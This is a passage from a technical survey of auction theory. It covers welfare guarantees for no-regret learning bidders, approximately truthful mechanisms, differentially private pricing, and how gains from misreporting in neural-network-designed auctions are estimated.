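| First-price auction for advertising slots | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| Bandwidth divided in proportion to bids | 2 − √3 | 1 | 27% |

The third is the type of auction in which Kolumbus and Nisan's simulated bids climbed and collapsed in an endless cycle.

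### How quickly the guarantee takes effect

The regret term usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, but learners can reach a slightly lower welfare guarantee much sooner. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and K possible bids, multiplicative weights with learning rate ε earns at least (1 − ε) times the total payoff of the best fixed bid, minus (ln K)/ε. If ε stays constant, the subtracted term averages only (ln K)/(εT) per round.

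In a first-price auction without overbidding, the half-value argument then guarantees average welfare of at least

(1 − ε)·v/2 − (ln K)/(εT).

With v = 1, 100 possible bids and 1,000 rounds, a rate of 0.1 guarantees about 0.40, compared with 0.36 from the usual bound. Dylan Foster and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to prove fast convergence to smoothness bounds for a wide class of learning rules.

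### Many auctions at once

Suppose a seller offers several items in separate first-price auctions at the same time, and each bidder wants only one. In an allocation with maximum welfare, each bidder gets at most one item. Each bidder could instead bid half their value on that item and 0 on the others. This would earn them at least half their value for the item, minus the price it sells for. No two bidders are assigned the same item, so these prices add up to at most the total revenue, and average welfare is again at least half the maximum. Using the random bid as the alternative raises this guarantee to 63%.

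Syrgkanis and Tardos prove in general that running (λ, μ)-smooth mechanisms simultaneously is also (λ, μ)-smooth, as long as the items are not complements, meaning that no item is worth more because the bidder also wins another. Formally, there must be a set of lists, each giving every item a value, such that the bidder's value for a bundle is the highest total any single list gives it. For example, someone who wants a table worth 1 or a desk worth 0.8, but not both, has the lists (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Bidders whose extra value from each item falls as they win more also meet the condition.

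Sellers therefore don't have to coordinate. If the auctions run one after another and a bidder values only the best item they win, the guaranteed share falls to λ/(μ + 1), or about 32% for first-price auctions.

Roughgarden and colleagues give an example, first studied in 1979, which shows that the 63% bound for simultaneous auctions cannot be raised. Two bidders each want one of two identical items. Each item is worth 1 to either bidder, and each bidder can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each picks an item at random and bids x or less with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 0.5. Half the time, both pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 instead of 2. With n bidders and n items, the share of unsold items approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows, so welfare approaches 63% of the maximum.

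The guarantee fails if items are complements. Someone who wants a pair of shoes may bid little on the left shoe for fear of losing the right one. Roughgarden and colleagues report that equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions can then achieve less than 1% of the maximum welfare. Other simple auctions do not solve the problem, because no family of auctions guarantees a constant share of the maximum welfare at every approximate equilibrium unless the number of bids each bidder submits can grow exponentially with the number of items.

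### Overbidding in second-price auctions

The second-price auction is truthful, but no-regret bidders can achieve almost no welfare in it. Suppose one bidder values the item at 0.01 and bids 1 in every round, while another values it at 1 and bids 0. The first bidder wins, pays nothing and earns 0.01, which is the most it could earn. The second would have to bid more than 1 to be sure of winning, and would then pay 1, so it cannot make a profit. Neither bidder has any regret, and they can repeat these bids forever, with welfare at 1% of the maximum.

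Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore define a weaker form of smoothness for mechanisms in which nobody overbids. In a second-price auction, the highest-value bidder could bid their true value v and earn at least v minus the winning bid. Without overbidding, the winning bid is at most the winner's value, which is the round's welfare. Ignoring regret, average welfare W is therefore at least v − W, and so at least v/2. More generally, the guaranteed share is λ/(1 + μ), where μ now multiplies the winning bids instead of the revenue.

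For one item with fixed values, this guarantee is much weaker than the earlier result that the highest-value bidder wins nearly every round. But it also covers simultaneous second-price auctions, where welfare can be as low as half the maximum. Suppose two bidders each want one item. Ann values A at 2 and B at 1, while Bob values A at 1 and B at 2. Ann bids 0 on A and 1 on B, and Bob bids 1 on A and 0 on B. Each wins the item they value less, pays nothing and earns a profit of 1. Winning the other item would cost 1 and also leave a profit of 1, so neither has any regret. Welfare is 2 instead of 4, although nobody overbids and bidding truthfully would be optimal in each auction on its own.

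In a single second-price auction, overbidding is weakly dominated, so bidders have some reason to avoid it. Roughgarden and colleagues note that overbidding is not always weakly dominated when several such auctions run at once.

### Greedy allocation rules

When bidders want bundles of items, finding the best allocation can take too much computation. A greedy rule accepts bids one at a time, starting with the most attractive and skipping any that conflict with an accepted bid, but it can miss the best allocation. Suppose one bidder offers 1.1 for A and B together, and two others offer 1 each, one for A and one for B. A rule that ranks bids by size accepts the 1.1 and rejects the other two, although they total 2.

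If each bidder wants one particular bundle of at most two items, this rule achieves at least half the maximum welfare when bids are truthful, because each accepted bid blocks at most two bids that win in the best allocation, and neither is larger than the accepted one. A rule that always achieves at least 1/c of the maximum welfare on truthful bids is called a c-approximation.

VCG payments do not solve the incentive problem here, because they generally make truthful bidding optimal only if the allocation is exactly optimal. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (Lucier and Borodin, 2009) shows that untruthful bidding reduces welfare only a little further. If winners pay their bids, the guaranteed share is 1/(c + δ), where δ shrinks exponentially as c grows. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that δ is at most 0.58. If winners instead pay their critical price, the lowest bid that would still have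 won, the guaranteed share is 1/(c + 1), provided nobody overbids.

| Approximation factor c | Truthful bids | Winners pay their bids | Winners pay critical prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | at least 39% | at least 33% |
| 10 | 10% | at least 9.5% | at least 9.1% |

Both results extend to coarse correlated equilibria, and so to no-regret bidders, because a bidder can win a blocked bundle by outbidding the accepted bids that block it. The prices needed to win each bundle in the best allocation add up to at most c times the sum of the accepted bids. The half-value argument then gives λ = 1/2 and μ = c, which guarantees a 1/(2c) share of the best possible welfare. A suitable random bid recovers most of the remaining factor of two.

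### New values every round

Hartline and colleagues prove that the same share, λ/max(1, μ), holds when bidders draw new values independently every round. The share is of the average of each round's maximum welfare, and the result requires bidders to have no regret for each of their possible values.

In a single first-price auction, the proof carries over directly because a bidder can always calculate half their own value. With several items, the alternative bid depends on which item the best allocation would give the bidder, which in turn depends on the rivals' unknown values. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical strategy in which the bidder draws rival values from the true distributions and bids as if they were real. Real bidders only need to have no regret relative to the resulting mixture of bids, so they don't have to make these draws or know the distributions.

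This step requires independent values. Roughgarden and colleagues report that when values are correlated, some smooth multi-item auctions have equilibria whose share of the maximum welfare falls towards zero as the market grows. The 63% bound for a single first-price auction still holds with correlated values, because the alternative bid used in its proof depends only on the bidder's own value.

### Better bounds at equilibrium

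If values are independent, a first-price auction has a much better guarantee at equilibrium. Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu proved in 2023 that every Bayesian Nash equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e² of the maximum welfare, or about 86.5%, and that this bound is exact. But the bound does not apply to all no-regret bidders, because a coarse correlated equilibrium can achieve only 81% when values are fixed, which is a special case of independent values.

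*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, October 2026) extends this result to nearly independent values. In the markets it studies, AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward for answering minus the cost of producing the answer. All models tend to do worse on hard prompts, so their values are correlated, but much of this correlation disappears once the bidders can see the prompt. The 86.5% bound then holds up to an error that approaches zero as the remaining dependence does.

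They also show that close competition improves the bound. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at α times the average highest value or more, equilibrium welfare is at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the maximum, or 82% when α is 0.5. If the competition sometimes fails, having more competitors helps. Suppose a given number of bidders reach 90% of the average highest value in at least 90% of auctions. The bound is still 63% with two such bidders, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

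To test this, Trivedi and colleagues simulated an auction among 110 language models on more than 30,000 prompts. Approximate equilibria achieved 99.2% of the maximum welfare, or 98.8% when bidders chose whichever of their near-best responses was worst for welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the best model for that type achieved 89.4%. The auction lost more welfare when one strong general model faced three weak specialists, up to 5.1% in the worst-case simulation. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

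These results do not cover bidders who are still learning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that welfare could then be much worse or better. Their bound for close competition can fail for no-regret bidders. In the 81% example by Feldman and colleagues, the values are 1 and about 0.73, for which the formula would guarantee 90%. The bound can fail because its proof relies on a change in which a bidder raises only their low bids and keeps the rest, and a bidder without ordinary regret may still gain from such a change.

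Trivedi and colleagues use "regret" to mean how much a bidder could gain on average by changing strategy while the rivals' strategies stay fixed. If no bidder can gain more than r, the 63% bound falls by at most n·r. The similar term in the half-value bound, n·R(T)/T, uses a learner's regret, which adds up payoffs over many rounds in which the rivals' strategies change.

A bidder can have no regret as a learner yet have large regret in this equilibrium sense in every round. In the earlier four-pair example, neither bidder has any regret as a learner, but in a round where both bid 0, either could gain 0.49 by bidding 0.01. The 86.5% bound and its extension require the current strategies to be close to an equilibrium, and low regret in learning does not guarantee that.

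### When no-regret bidding is too hard to compute

With many items, bidders may be unable to compute no-regret bids in a reasonable time. If a bidder can make 100 possible bids on each of 20 items, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations of bids. Even with this many, multiplicative weights has a regret bound of only about 0.02 per round after a million rounds, but the bidder would have to update 10⁴⁰ weights every round.

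Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015) prove in *Learning in Auctions* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no learning algorithm for simultaneous second-price auctions has both a running time and a regret bound that are polynomial in the relevant quantities. This holds even for a bidder who wants only one item and values all items equally, and even if the rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution.

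The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a nearly best response to a given list of equally likely combinations of rival bids. An efficient no-regret learner could solve this problem by bidding repeatedly against random draws from the list. Once its average regret was small, at least one of its bids would have to be nearly optimal. The result concerns the hardest cases, so some real bidders may face easier problems.

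Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker goal that still guarantees good welfare. A "no-envy" learner does nearly as well as if they had bought the best fixed bundle in every round at the prices set by rivals' bids. For bidders without complements, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves this without overbidding, provided the bidder can quickly find their favourite bundle at any given prices. After T rounds, the bound on the algorithm's average shortfall is proportional to 1/√T, but it grows with the square of the number of items.

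The half-of-maximum guarantee for second-price auctions needs only this weaker property. Each bidder earns at least the value of their bundle in the best allocation minus its average price. If no one overbids, these prices add up to at most the welfare achieved, so welfare is again at least half the maximum.

Computation can also limit how quickly learners do better than the guarantee. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) show that in two-player games with n actions per player, computationally bounded learners need roughly n rounds to come very close to both equilibrium and the best achievable welfare, even if they know the whole game and can coordinate. This is because the time-average of play after T rounds is a mixture of T distributions in which the players randomise independently, and finding a near-equilibrium mixture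 with nearly the best welfare is NP-hard when T is much smaller than n. The result concerns general games, and the additional structure of auctions may make efficient outcomes easier to reach.

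## What makes a mechanism only approximately truthful, and how is the gap measured?

Designers often let participants gain a little by lying because exact truthfulness conflicts with something else they want. *Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) lists several such conflicts. For example, a truthful market for buyers and sellers cannot always be efficient without either a subsidy or forcing someone to trade at a loss. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) adds practical reasons. Simple rules that give participants a reason to lie can be easier to explain than truthful ones, and a VCG auction generally requires bidders to report a value for every bundle of items, which means about a million bundles when there are 20 items.

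The usual defence of an ε-truthful mechanism is that a bidder can gain at most ε by lying, and won't look for a profitable lie if the effort outweighs that gain. This is less convincing for a learning program, which tries false bids anyway.

### Approximate VCG auctions

In a VCG auction, winners pay for the value that the others lose. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows that a bidder's payoff then equals total welfare, counting the bidder's true value and the others' reported values, minus an amount the bidder cannot affect. The bidder therefore wants the auction to find the allocation with the highest welfare, and if it always does, bidding truthfully is best.

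But finding this allocation is NP-hard, even if each bidder wants only one particular bundle. If the seller uses a faster, approximate algorithm with the same payment formula, a bidder may gain by lying to steer the algorithm towards a better allocation.

In an example from *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Red values item A at 10, Green values A and B together at 19, and Blue values B at 8. A greedy algorithm ranks bids by their amount per item, which is 10 for Red, 9.5 for Green and 8 for Blue. It accepts Red's bid, skips Green's because A is taken, and accepts Blue's. Without Red, Green would have won and the other bidders would have received a total value of 19 instead of 8, so Red pays the difference of 11 for an item it values at 10.

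| Red's bid | Winners | Welfare | Red pays | Red's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true value) | Red and Blue | 18 | 11 | −1 |
| 9 | Green | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Red gains 1 by lying, which is exactly the welfare that the algorithm missed. In general, the gain can never exceed the missed welfare. If an algorithm always achieves at least 1/(1 + δ) of the maximum welfare V, no lie gains more than

V − V/(1 + δ) = δV/(1 + δ).

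*Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2005) proves this bound for an auction of many identical units. The algorithm's running time is proportional to n³/δ for n bidders, so halving δ doubles the time. The bound grows with the bidders' total welfare, so it is weak in large auctions. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 winners who each receive a value of 1, the bound on a bidder's gain from lying is 9.9, far more than any one bidder's value.

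Nisan and Ronen prove that almost any shortcut in choosing the allocation makes an auction with VCG payments untruthful. If such an auction always gives an item to the only bidder who wants it, it can be truthful only if it finds the optimal allocation.

A different payment rule can sometimes restore truthfulness. If each bidder wants one particular bundle, the greedy auction becomes truthful when winners pay their critical price, which is 9.5 for Red. For more general preferences, Nisan and Ronen propose letting bidders suggest other inputs for the algorithm to try. Red could report 10 and ask the algorithm to try 9 as well, and the auction would choose the better of the two allocations. Bidders then have no reason to tell a lie they know about, though they might still gain from one they haven't discovered.

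### Large markets

In a uniform-price auction, a seller offers many identical units and every winner pays the same price per unit. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) analyses a version in which this price is the highest at which demand meets or exceeds supply.

A bidder can gain by asking for fewer units than she wants. Suppose there are three units. Ann wants two and values each at 10, Bob wants one at 8, and Carol wants one at 5. If everyone is truthful, the price is 8 and Ann earns 2 on each of her two units, or 4 in total. If she asks for only one unit, the price falls to 5 and she earns 5.

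In a large market, a single bidder rarely affects the price. Azevedo and Budish compare this to tossing a fair coin many times, where one toss seldom decides whether at least half are heads. One toss decides the majority only if the others split evenly. The chance of that is about 2.5% with 1,000 other tosses and about 0.25% with 100,000.

They call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if the gain from lying vanishes in this way. Suppose the n − 1 other bidders' reports r are independent draws from a distribution m that gives every possible report a positive probability. For every such m and every ε > 0, there must be a market size beyond which

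E[u(v, r)] ≥ E[u(b, r)] − ε

for every true value v and false report b, where u is the payoff of a bidder whose true value is v.

The uniform-price auction meets this condition but is not ε-truthful for small ε, however many bidders there are. Suppose there are two units per bidder and each bidder values two units at $100 each. If all bid truthfully, the price is $100 and they earn nothing. If one bidder asks for only one unit, demand falls below supply, the price drops to zero and that bidder earns $100. Azevedo and Budish consider this kind of lie unrealistic because it requires very detailed knowledge of the other bids. Their definition excludes it by requiring every report to be possible.

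A pay-as-bid auction, in which winners pay their own bids, fails the condition because even a bidder who cannot affect the cutoff for winning would gain by bidding just above it instead of bidding their value.

One way to show that a mechanism passes is to check that no bidder would prefer another's outcome. A bidder who pretends to be another gets that bidder's outcome and slightly changes the overall distribution of reports. The first effect brings no gain if nobody envies anyone else, and the second vanishes as the market grows.

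Azevedo and Budish classify mechanisms for auctions, school choice and course allocation by whether they are strategy-proof in the large. They find that the ones known to suffer from serious misreporting in practice all fail this condition.

### Differentially private mechanisms

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, limit the gain from lying by limiting how much any one report can affect the outcome. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report changes the expected value of any non-negative payoff from the outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can therefore raise a bidder's expected payoff by at most exp(ε) − 1, which is less than 2ε when ε is at most 1. Pai and Roth (2018) call such a mechanism 2ε-truthful in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. If k bidders lie together and k is much smaller than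 1/ε, the bound is about 2kε.

Pai and Roth illustrate this with a seller of software who can make unlimited copies at no cost. Each of n buyers has a value between 0 and 1, and the seller wants to choose the single price that earns the most. Instead of always choosing that price, the mechanism draws a price p with probability proportional to

exp(ε·Rev(p)/2),

where Rev(p) is the revenue at price p according to the buyers' reports. This has the same form as multiplicative weights, with revenue in place of past payoffs. One report changes the revenue at any price by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). The sum of the weights changes by at most the same factor, so each price's probability changes by at most exp(ε).

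With n buyers, the seller's revenue falls short of the revenue from the best single price by an amount proportional to (log n)/ε. Pai and Roth compare this with an exactly truthful auction whose shortfall is proportional to √n. Ignoring constants, with a million buyers and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is about 140, compared with 1,000 for the exactly truthful auction.

The drawback is that if a report barely affects the outcome, lying barely reduces one's payoff. Every report, including the truth, is then approximately optimal. Pai and Roth address this in the software auction by making reports binding, so that anyone who reports a value at or above the price has to buy. Exaggerating one's value then risks buying at a loss.

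### Auctions learned by neural networks

Myerson's theorem gives the revenue-maximising auction for one item, but in 2017 there was no comparable formula for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to design auctions. Their system, RegretNet, has one network that turns bids into each bidder's chances of winning the items and another that sets the payments. It is trained on 640,000 random sets of bidders' values, with the aim of raising high revenue while leaving bidders nothing to gain from lying about their values.

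For every set of values, the training procedure searches for each bidder's most profitable lie. It starts from some false report and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. Let G be the average gain from these lies, added up over bidders. With the same weight λ for every bidder, the networks minimise

−revenue + λG + (ρ/2)G².

Training raises λ as long as lying still brings some gain, so the objective penalizes lying more and more heavily. This makes the gain very small but does not guarantee that it reaches zero.

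In most tests by Dütting and colleagues, the average gain from misreporting is below 0.001. For one bidder and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, RegretNet earns 0.554, which is more than the best truthful auction earns (0.550) only because RegretNet is not exactly truthful.

Dütting and colleagues use "ex post regret" to mean the most that a bidder could gain in one round by lying instead of telling the truth, given the others' reports. It depends on the auction's rules and the bidders' values, not on how anyone has actually bid. A learner's regret instead compares the bids they made over many rounds with the best fixed bid. In a second-price auction, ex post regret is always zero, but a learner who bids badly can still have high regret.

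### Definitions of the gap

The main definitions of approximate truthfulness differ in what a bidder knows when choosing a lie and in whether they measure the worst-case or average gain from lying. The table applies them to a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, assuming the rival bids truthfully. A truthful bidder who wins pays their full value and earns nothing, so any profit is a gain from lying.

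| Definition | What the bidder knows about rivals' reports | What must be small | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-truthful (worst case) | The exact reports | The gain for every value and all rival reports | 1 |
| Average ex post gain, as in RegretNet | The exact reports | The gain from the best lie, averaged over all bidders' values | 0.17 |
| Interim | Their distribution | The expected gain for every value and every lie | 0.25 |
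| Strategy-proof in the large | Their distribution, which can be any that makes every report possible | The expected gain in a large enough market | Pass or fail, so no single number |

In the worst case, the bidder's value is 1 and the rival bids 0, so a bid just above 0 gains almost 1. A bidder with value v who knows the rival's bid can bid just above it whenever it is below v. This gains v²/2 on average over the rival's bids, and 1/6 on average over both the rival's bids and v. A bidder who knows only the distribution of the rival's bid does best by bidding v/2, which gains v²/4 on average, or at most 0.25.

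A small worst-case gap guarantees a small gap under the other definitions, but not the other way round. A small average can also hide large gains, since an average of 0.001 is compatible with a gain of 0.1 in one of every hundred auctions. Lubin and Parkes therefore also discuss percentiles, such as the gain that bidders exceed only 5% of the time.

### Estimating the gap from samples

The average gains depend on the distribution of bidders' values, which a designer usually doesn't know. Balcan and colleagues show how to estimate the interim gap from N samples of the other bidders' values. The designer calculates the average gain over the samples for each pair of a true value and a false report, then takes the largest average. Since there are infinitely many pairs, the designer checks only those on a grid.

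Checking only a grid of bids can miss profitable lies because a tiny change in a bid can turn a loss into a win. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, a bidder in a first-price auction has value 1, and the grid is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the rival's sampled values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best grid bid is 0.5, which gains 0.25 on average. The best possible gain is close to 0.3. But if the samples all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, grid bids up to 0.75 lose, and a bid of 1 wins but gains nothing. The estimated gap is then zero, although a bid just above 0.85 would gain almost 0.15.

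Balcan and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid gives a good estimate of the gap if bidders' values are not too concentrated in any small range. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so a hundred times as many samples reduce it by a factor of ten. Their results cover first-price, uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions, among others. They don't try to estimate the worst-case gap, because the reports that make lying most profitable may never appear in a sample.

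### Missed lies in neural auctions

With ten items, even a coarse grid of possible bids has too many combinations to check, so designers of neural auctions test them with the same kind of gradual search used in training. The gap is at least as large as the bidder's gain from any lie the search finds, but the search may miss a more profitable lie.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) finds that some published regret estimates are far too low. RegretNet's original test starts from 1,000 random lies and improves each one for 2,000 steps. The test for ALGnet, a later system, uses 300 lies and 300 steps. The test for RegretFormer, introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), uses only one starting lie and 1,000 steps.

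The new method first finds the best lie about each item separately. It then uses these lies, alone and in combination, as starting points for the search. For RegretFormer, it adds random starting points.

| Auction | Bidders and items | Original estimate of average gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.0052 | 0.366 |
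| RegretFormer, trained with a stricter limit | 2 and 2 | 0.00004 | 0.018 |

For three bidders and ten items, the estimated gain from lying in RegretFormer's auction rises about seventyfold, to about 7% of a bidder's average value for all ten items (each is worth 0.5 on average). RegretFormer's reported revenue in this setting was higher than RegretNet's, 6.18 compared with 5.54, but the comparison means little if bidders can gain this much by lying.

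For ALGnet, the original estimate is below 0.0022, the gain from the best lie about a single item, so the original search missed simple lies as well as complicated ones. A more thorough search of the original kind finds nearly the same gap as the new method but can take far longer. With five bidders and ten items, it took 217 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for the new method. The new estimates could still be too low, since they also come from a search.

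For a single item, a designer can avoid this search by proving that the auction is truthful. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, October 2026) uses networks small enough to check exactly that a winner who raises their bid still wins. A failed check produces examples for further training, and a final repair step can remove any remaining violations. Winners pay their critical price, the lowest bid that would still have won, which makes the auction exactly truthful. In one set of tests, average revenue is within 0.26% of an upper bound that truthful auctions generally cannot reach. A version of RegretNet made exactly truthful in the same way falls 2.7% short of that bound.

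## Do learners stay close to the truth when the mechanism is only approximately truthful?

In an ε-truthful mechanism, everyone telling the truth is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains more than ε by lying if everyone else reports truthfully. A bidder who always tells the truth also has an average regret of at most ε, whatever the others do. Both guarantees concern only payoffs, and a learner can earn nearly as much as an honest bidder while reporting something quite different from the truth.

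In a strictly truthful mechanism, a bidder with little regret must nearly always report the truth, because each false report adds at least γ to their regret. In an ε-truthful mechanism, a false report can lower regret by up to ε, so a bidder with little regret may lie any number of times. If one particular lie gains exactly ε in every round, a no-regret learner must lie in nearly all rounds.

### When large lies are costly

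Learners do stay near the truth if large lies are costly. Suppose every report far from the truth loses at least γ compared with the truth, whatever the others do, while reports near the truth gain at most ε. Let f be the share of rounds in which a bidder makes a far report. Compared with always telling the truth, the bidder loses at least γf on average from far reports and gains at most ε(1 − f) from the others. The difference cannot exceed the bidder's average regret:

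γf − ε(1 − f) ≤ R(T)/T.

Rearranging gives

f ≤ (R(T)/T + ε)/(γ + ε).

With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, the limit is about 9% once average regret has vanished. After a million rounds of multiplicative weights with 100 possible reports, it is about 17%. After 10,000 rounds it is 87%, which rules out very little.

A bidder can stay at 9% only by switching among near reports in step with the rivals, so that no single near report would have earned as much. Common learning rules abandon far reports altogether. A mean-based learner does so because the total payoffs of far reports fall behind the truth's by at least γ per round, and a bidder without swap regret does so because replacing each far report with the truth would gain at least γ.

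The range of reports that count as "near" the truth can still be wide. Suppose a seller draws a price at random between 0 and 1 and sells to a bidder whose report is at least that price. A bidder who reports x below their true value misses a profitable purchase in a share x of rounds. Those purchases would have earned x/2 on average, so the lie costs x²/2 per round. Now suppose the seller also pays a bonus of up to 0.005 that depends on the report. A lie of 0.1 costs 0.005, so the bonus can move a bidder's report by up to 0.1, or twenty times its own size. Only reports off by more than about 0.33 are sure to earn at least 0.05 less than a truthful report once the bonus is included.

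### A small rebate in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can lie without lowering their payoff, so even a tiny incentive can move their bid far from their value. As a constructed example, suppose the seller runs a second-price auction for bidders with values 1 and 0.5 and also pays each of them a rebate of ε(1 − bid). The auction is truthful without the rebate, and the rebate is never more than ε, so the combination is ε-truthful. To keep the example solvable, the high bidder may bid only 1 or 0.1, and the low bidder only 0.5 or 0. The table shows the outcomes for ε = 0.01, with the long-run share of rounds in the last column.

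| High bid | Low bid | High bidder's payoff | Low bidder's payoff | Price | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.78% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 96.97% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.009 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.23% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

If both bidders start by bidding truthfully, the low bidder loses anyway and can get a larger rebate by bidding 0. The high bidder can then win with 0.1 and collect a rebate too. But against a bid of 0.1, the low bidder can win at a profit by bidding 0.5. The high bidder then returns to 1, and the cycle starts again.

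The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. Bidding 0.1 instead of 1 earns the high bidder an extra 0.009 in rebates but costs 0.5 whenever the low bidder bids 0.5, so the high bidder is indifferent if that happens in 1.8% of rounds. Bidding 0.5 costs the low bidder 0.005 in rebates but gains 0.4 whenever the high bidder bids 0.1, so the low bidder is indifferent if that happens in 1.25% of rounds.

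No-regret play must average out to this equilibrium in the long run. Each bidder has only two possible bids, so the time-average of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and this game has only one. Each of its four incentive conditions caps how often one pair of bids can occur relative to the next pair in the cycle. The four caps multiply to exactly 1, so all four conditions must hold with equality, which gives the shares in the table.

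The low bidder thus goes from bidding truthfully in every round to doing so in 1.8% of rounds, and the average price falls from 0.5 to about 0.009. The seller pays about 0.010 per round in rebates, so it loses money overall. Yet the wrong bidder wins in only about 0.02% of rounds.

A smaller rebate lowers the long-run price. The average price is about 0.9ε, because the low bidder needs to bid 0.5 only often enough to cancel the high bidder's gain from the rebate. With no rebate, truthful bidding is an equilibrium again.

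The cycle also arises when both bidders can make any whole-cent bid up to their value, because no pair of bids is stable. A losing bidder with a positive bid would drop to 0, the winner would then drop to 0.01, and the loser could win with 0.02. But with this many possible bids, the average play of no-regret learners need not be a Nash equilibrium.

*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives an abstract example with the same structure. Two games differ in a single payoff, which is a tiny positive number θ in one and −θ in the other. In the first game, players who keep switching to better replies settle on an equilibrium where the first player always chooses action B. In the second, they cycle forever, and in the only equilibrium the first player chooses B a third of the time, however small θ is.

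They also show that small changes to the payoffs of a potential game do little harm. In a potential game, a single function rises or falls by exactly what a player gains or loses by changing action, so better replies cannot cycle. If a game's gains from changing action are within δ of those in a potential game with h combinations of actions, better replies end in a set of combinations where no player can gain more than δh by changing action.

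This result does not help in the rebate auction. The bidders' gains around the cycle add up to 0.9, while in a potential game they would add up to zero. Dividing this difference by the four steps gives a distance of 0.225 to the nearest potential game, for any ε. With four combinations of bids, the theorem then guarantees only that no bidder can gain more than 0.9, which is nearly the full value of the item.

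### How long a small gain goes unnoticed

A learner needs time to notice a small gain. Under multiplicative weights with learning rate η, a lie that earns ε more than the truth in every round has exp(ηεt) times the truth's weight after t rounds. This ratio stays close to 1 until t is about 1/(ηε). Aggarwal and colleagues give 1/√T as the usual learning rate for a run of T rounds, so the gain begins to matter after about

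√T/ε

rounds. If ε is well below 1/√T, that point lies beyond the end of the run, and the learner treats the lie and the truth as equally good. Put the other way round, a run has to last about 1/ε² rounds before a learner with the usual rate responds to a gain of ε. That is 10,000 rounds for a gain of 0.01 and 100 million for a gain of 0.0001.

Suppose, for example, that both bidders in the rebate auction use multiplicative weights for a million rounds, with equal starting weights and a learning rate of 0.001. In the first few thousand rounds, the high bidder sometimes bids low, so the low bidder learns to bid 0.5 about 71% of the time. After that, the high bidder almost always bids 1, and the rebate slowly weakens the low bidder's preference for bidding truthfully. The table gives approximate averages over the whole run, calculated from expected payoffs.

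| ε | Rounds until a gain of ε matters | Low bidder truthful | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 66% | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 10 million | 71% | 0.35 |

In a run of this length, a smaller ε keeps the price higher, although it lowers the price in the long run. Even with ε = 0.01, a million rounds is far too short to reach the equilibrium averages. While the low bidder is still giving up truthful bids, the high bidder's bid of 1 earns 0.5 more than a bid of 0.1 in each of about 250,000 rounds, for a total lead of about 125,000. The rebate of 0.009 per round takes about 14 million rounds to cancel this lead, and the high bidder starts to try 0.1 only after that. The equilibrium price of 0.009 therefore applies only to extremely long runs. A bidder who learns faster than the usual rate responds sooner, after about 5,000 rounds for ε = 0.01 and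 a learning rate of 0.02.

These time scales make it important to measure ε correctly. For one of RegretFormer's auctions, You and colleagues raised the estimated gain from lying from 0.00004 to 0.018. At a learning rate of 0.001, a steady gain of 0.00004 would begin to matter only after 25 million rounds, compared with about 56,000 rounds for a gain of 0.018. Both estimates overstate what a learner could earn by lying, because they assume a bidder who knows the rivals' reports.

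*Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) studies a seller facing a "satisficing" buyer, who may choose any report whose payoff is within ε of the best. A no-regret learner resembles this buyer early on, when its average regret is still large, but the resemblance fades over time because the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero while the buyer's tolerance stays at ε.

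### When every report is almost equally good

In a differentially private mechanism, lying barely lowers an agent's expected payoff. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, first raised the objection that every report is then approximately dominant. They prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the privacy parameter ε is below 1, changing a report changes the agent's expected payoff by less than 2ε, whatever the others do.

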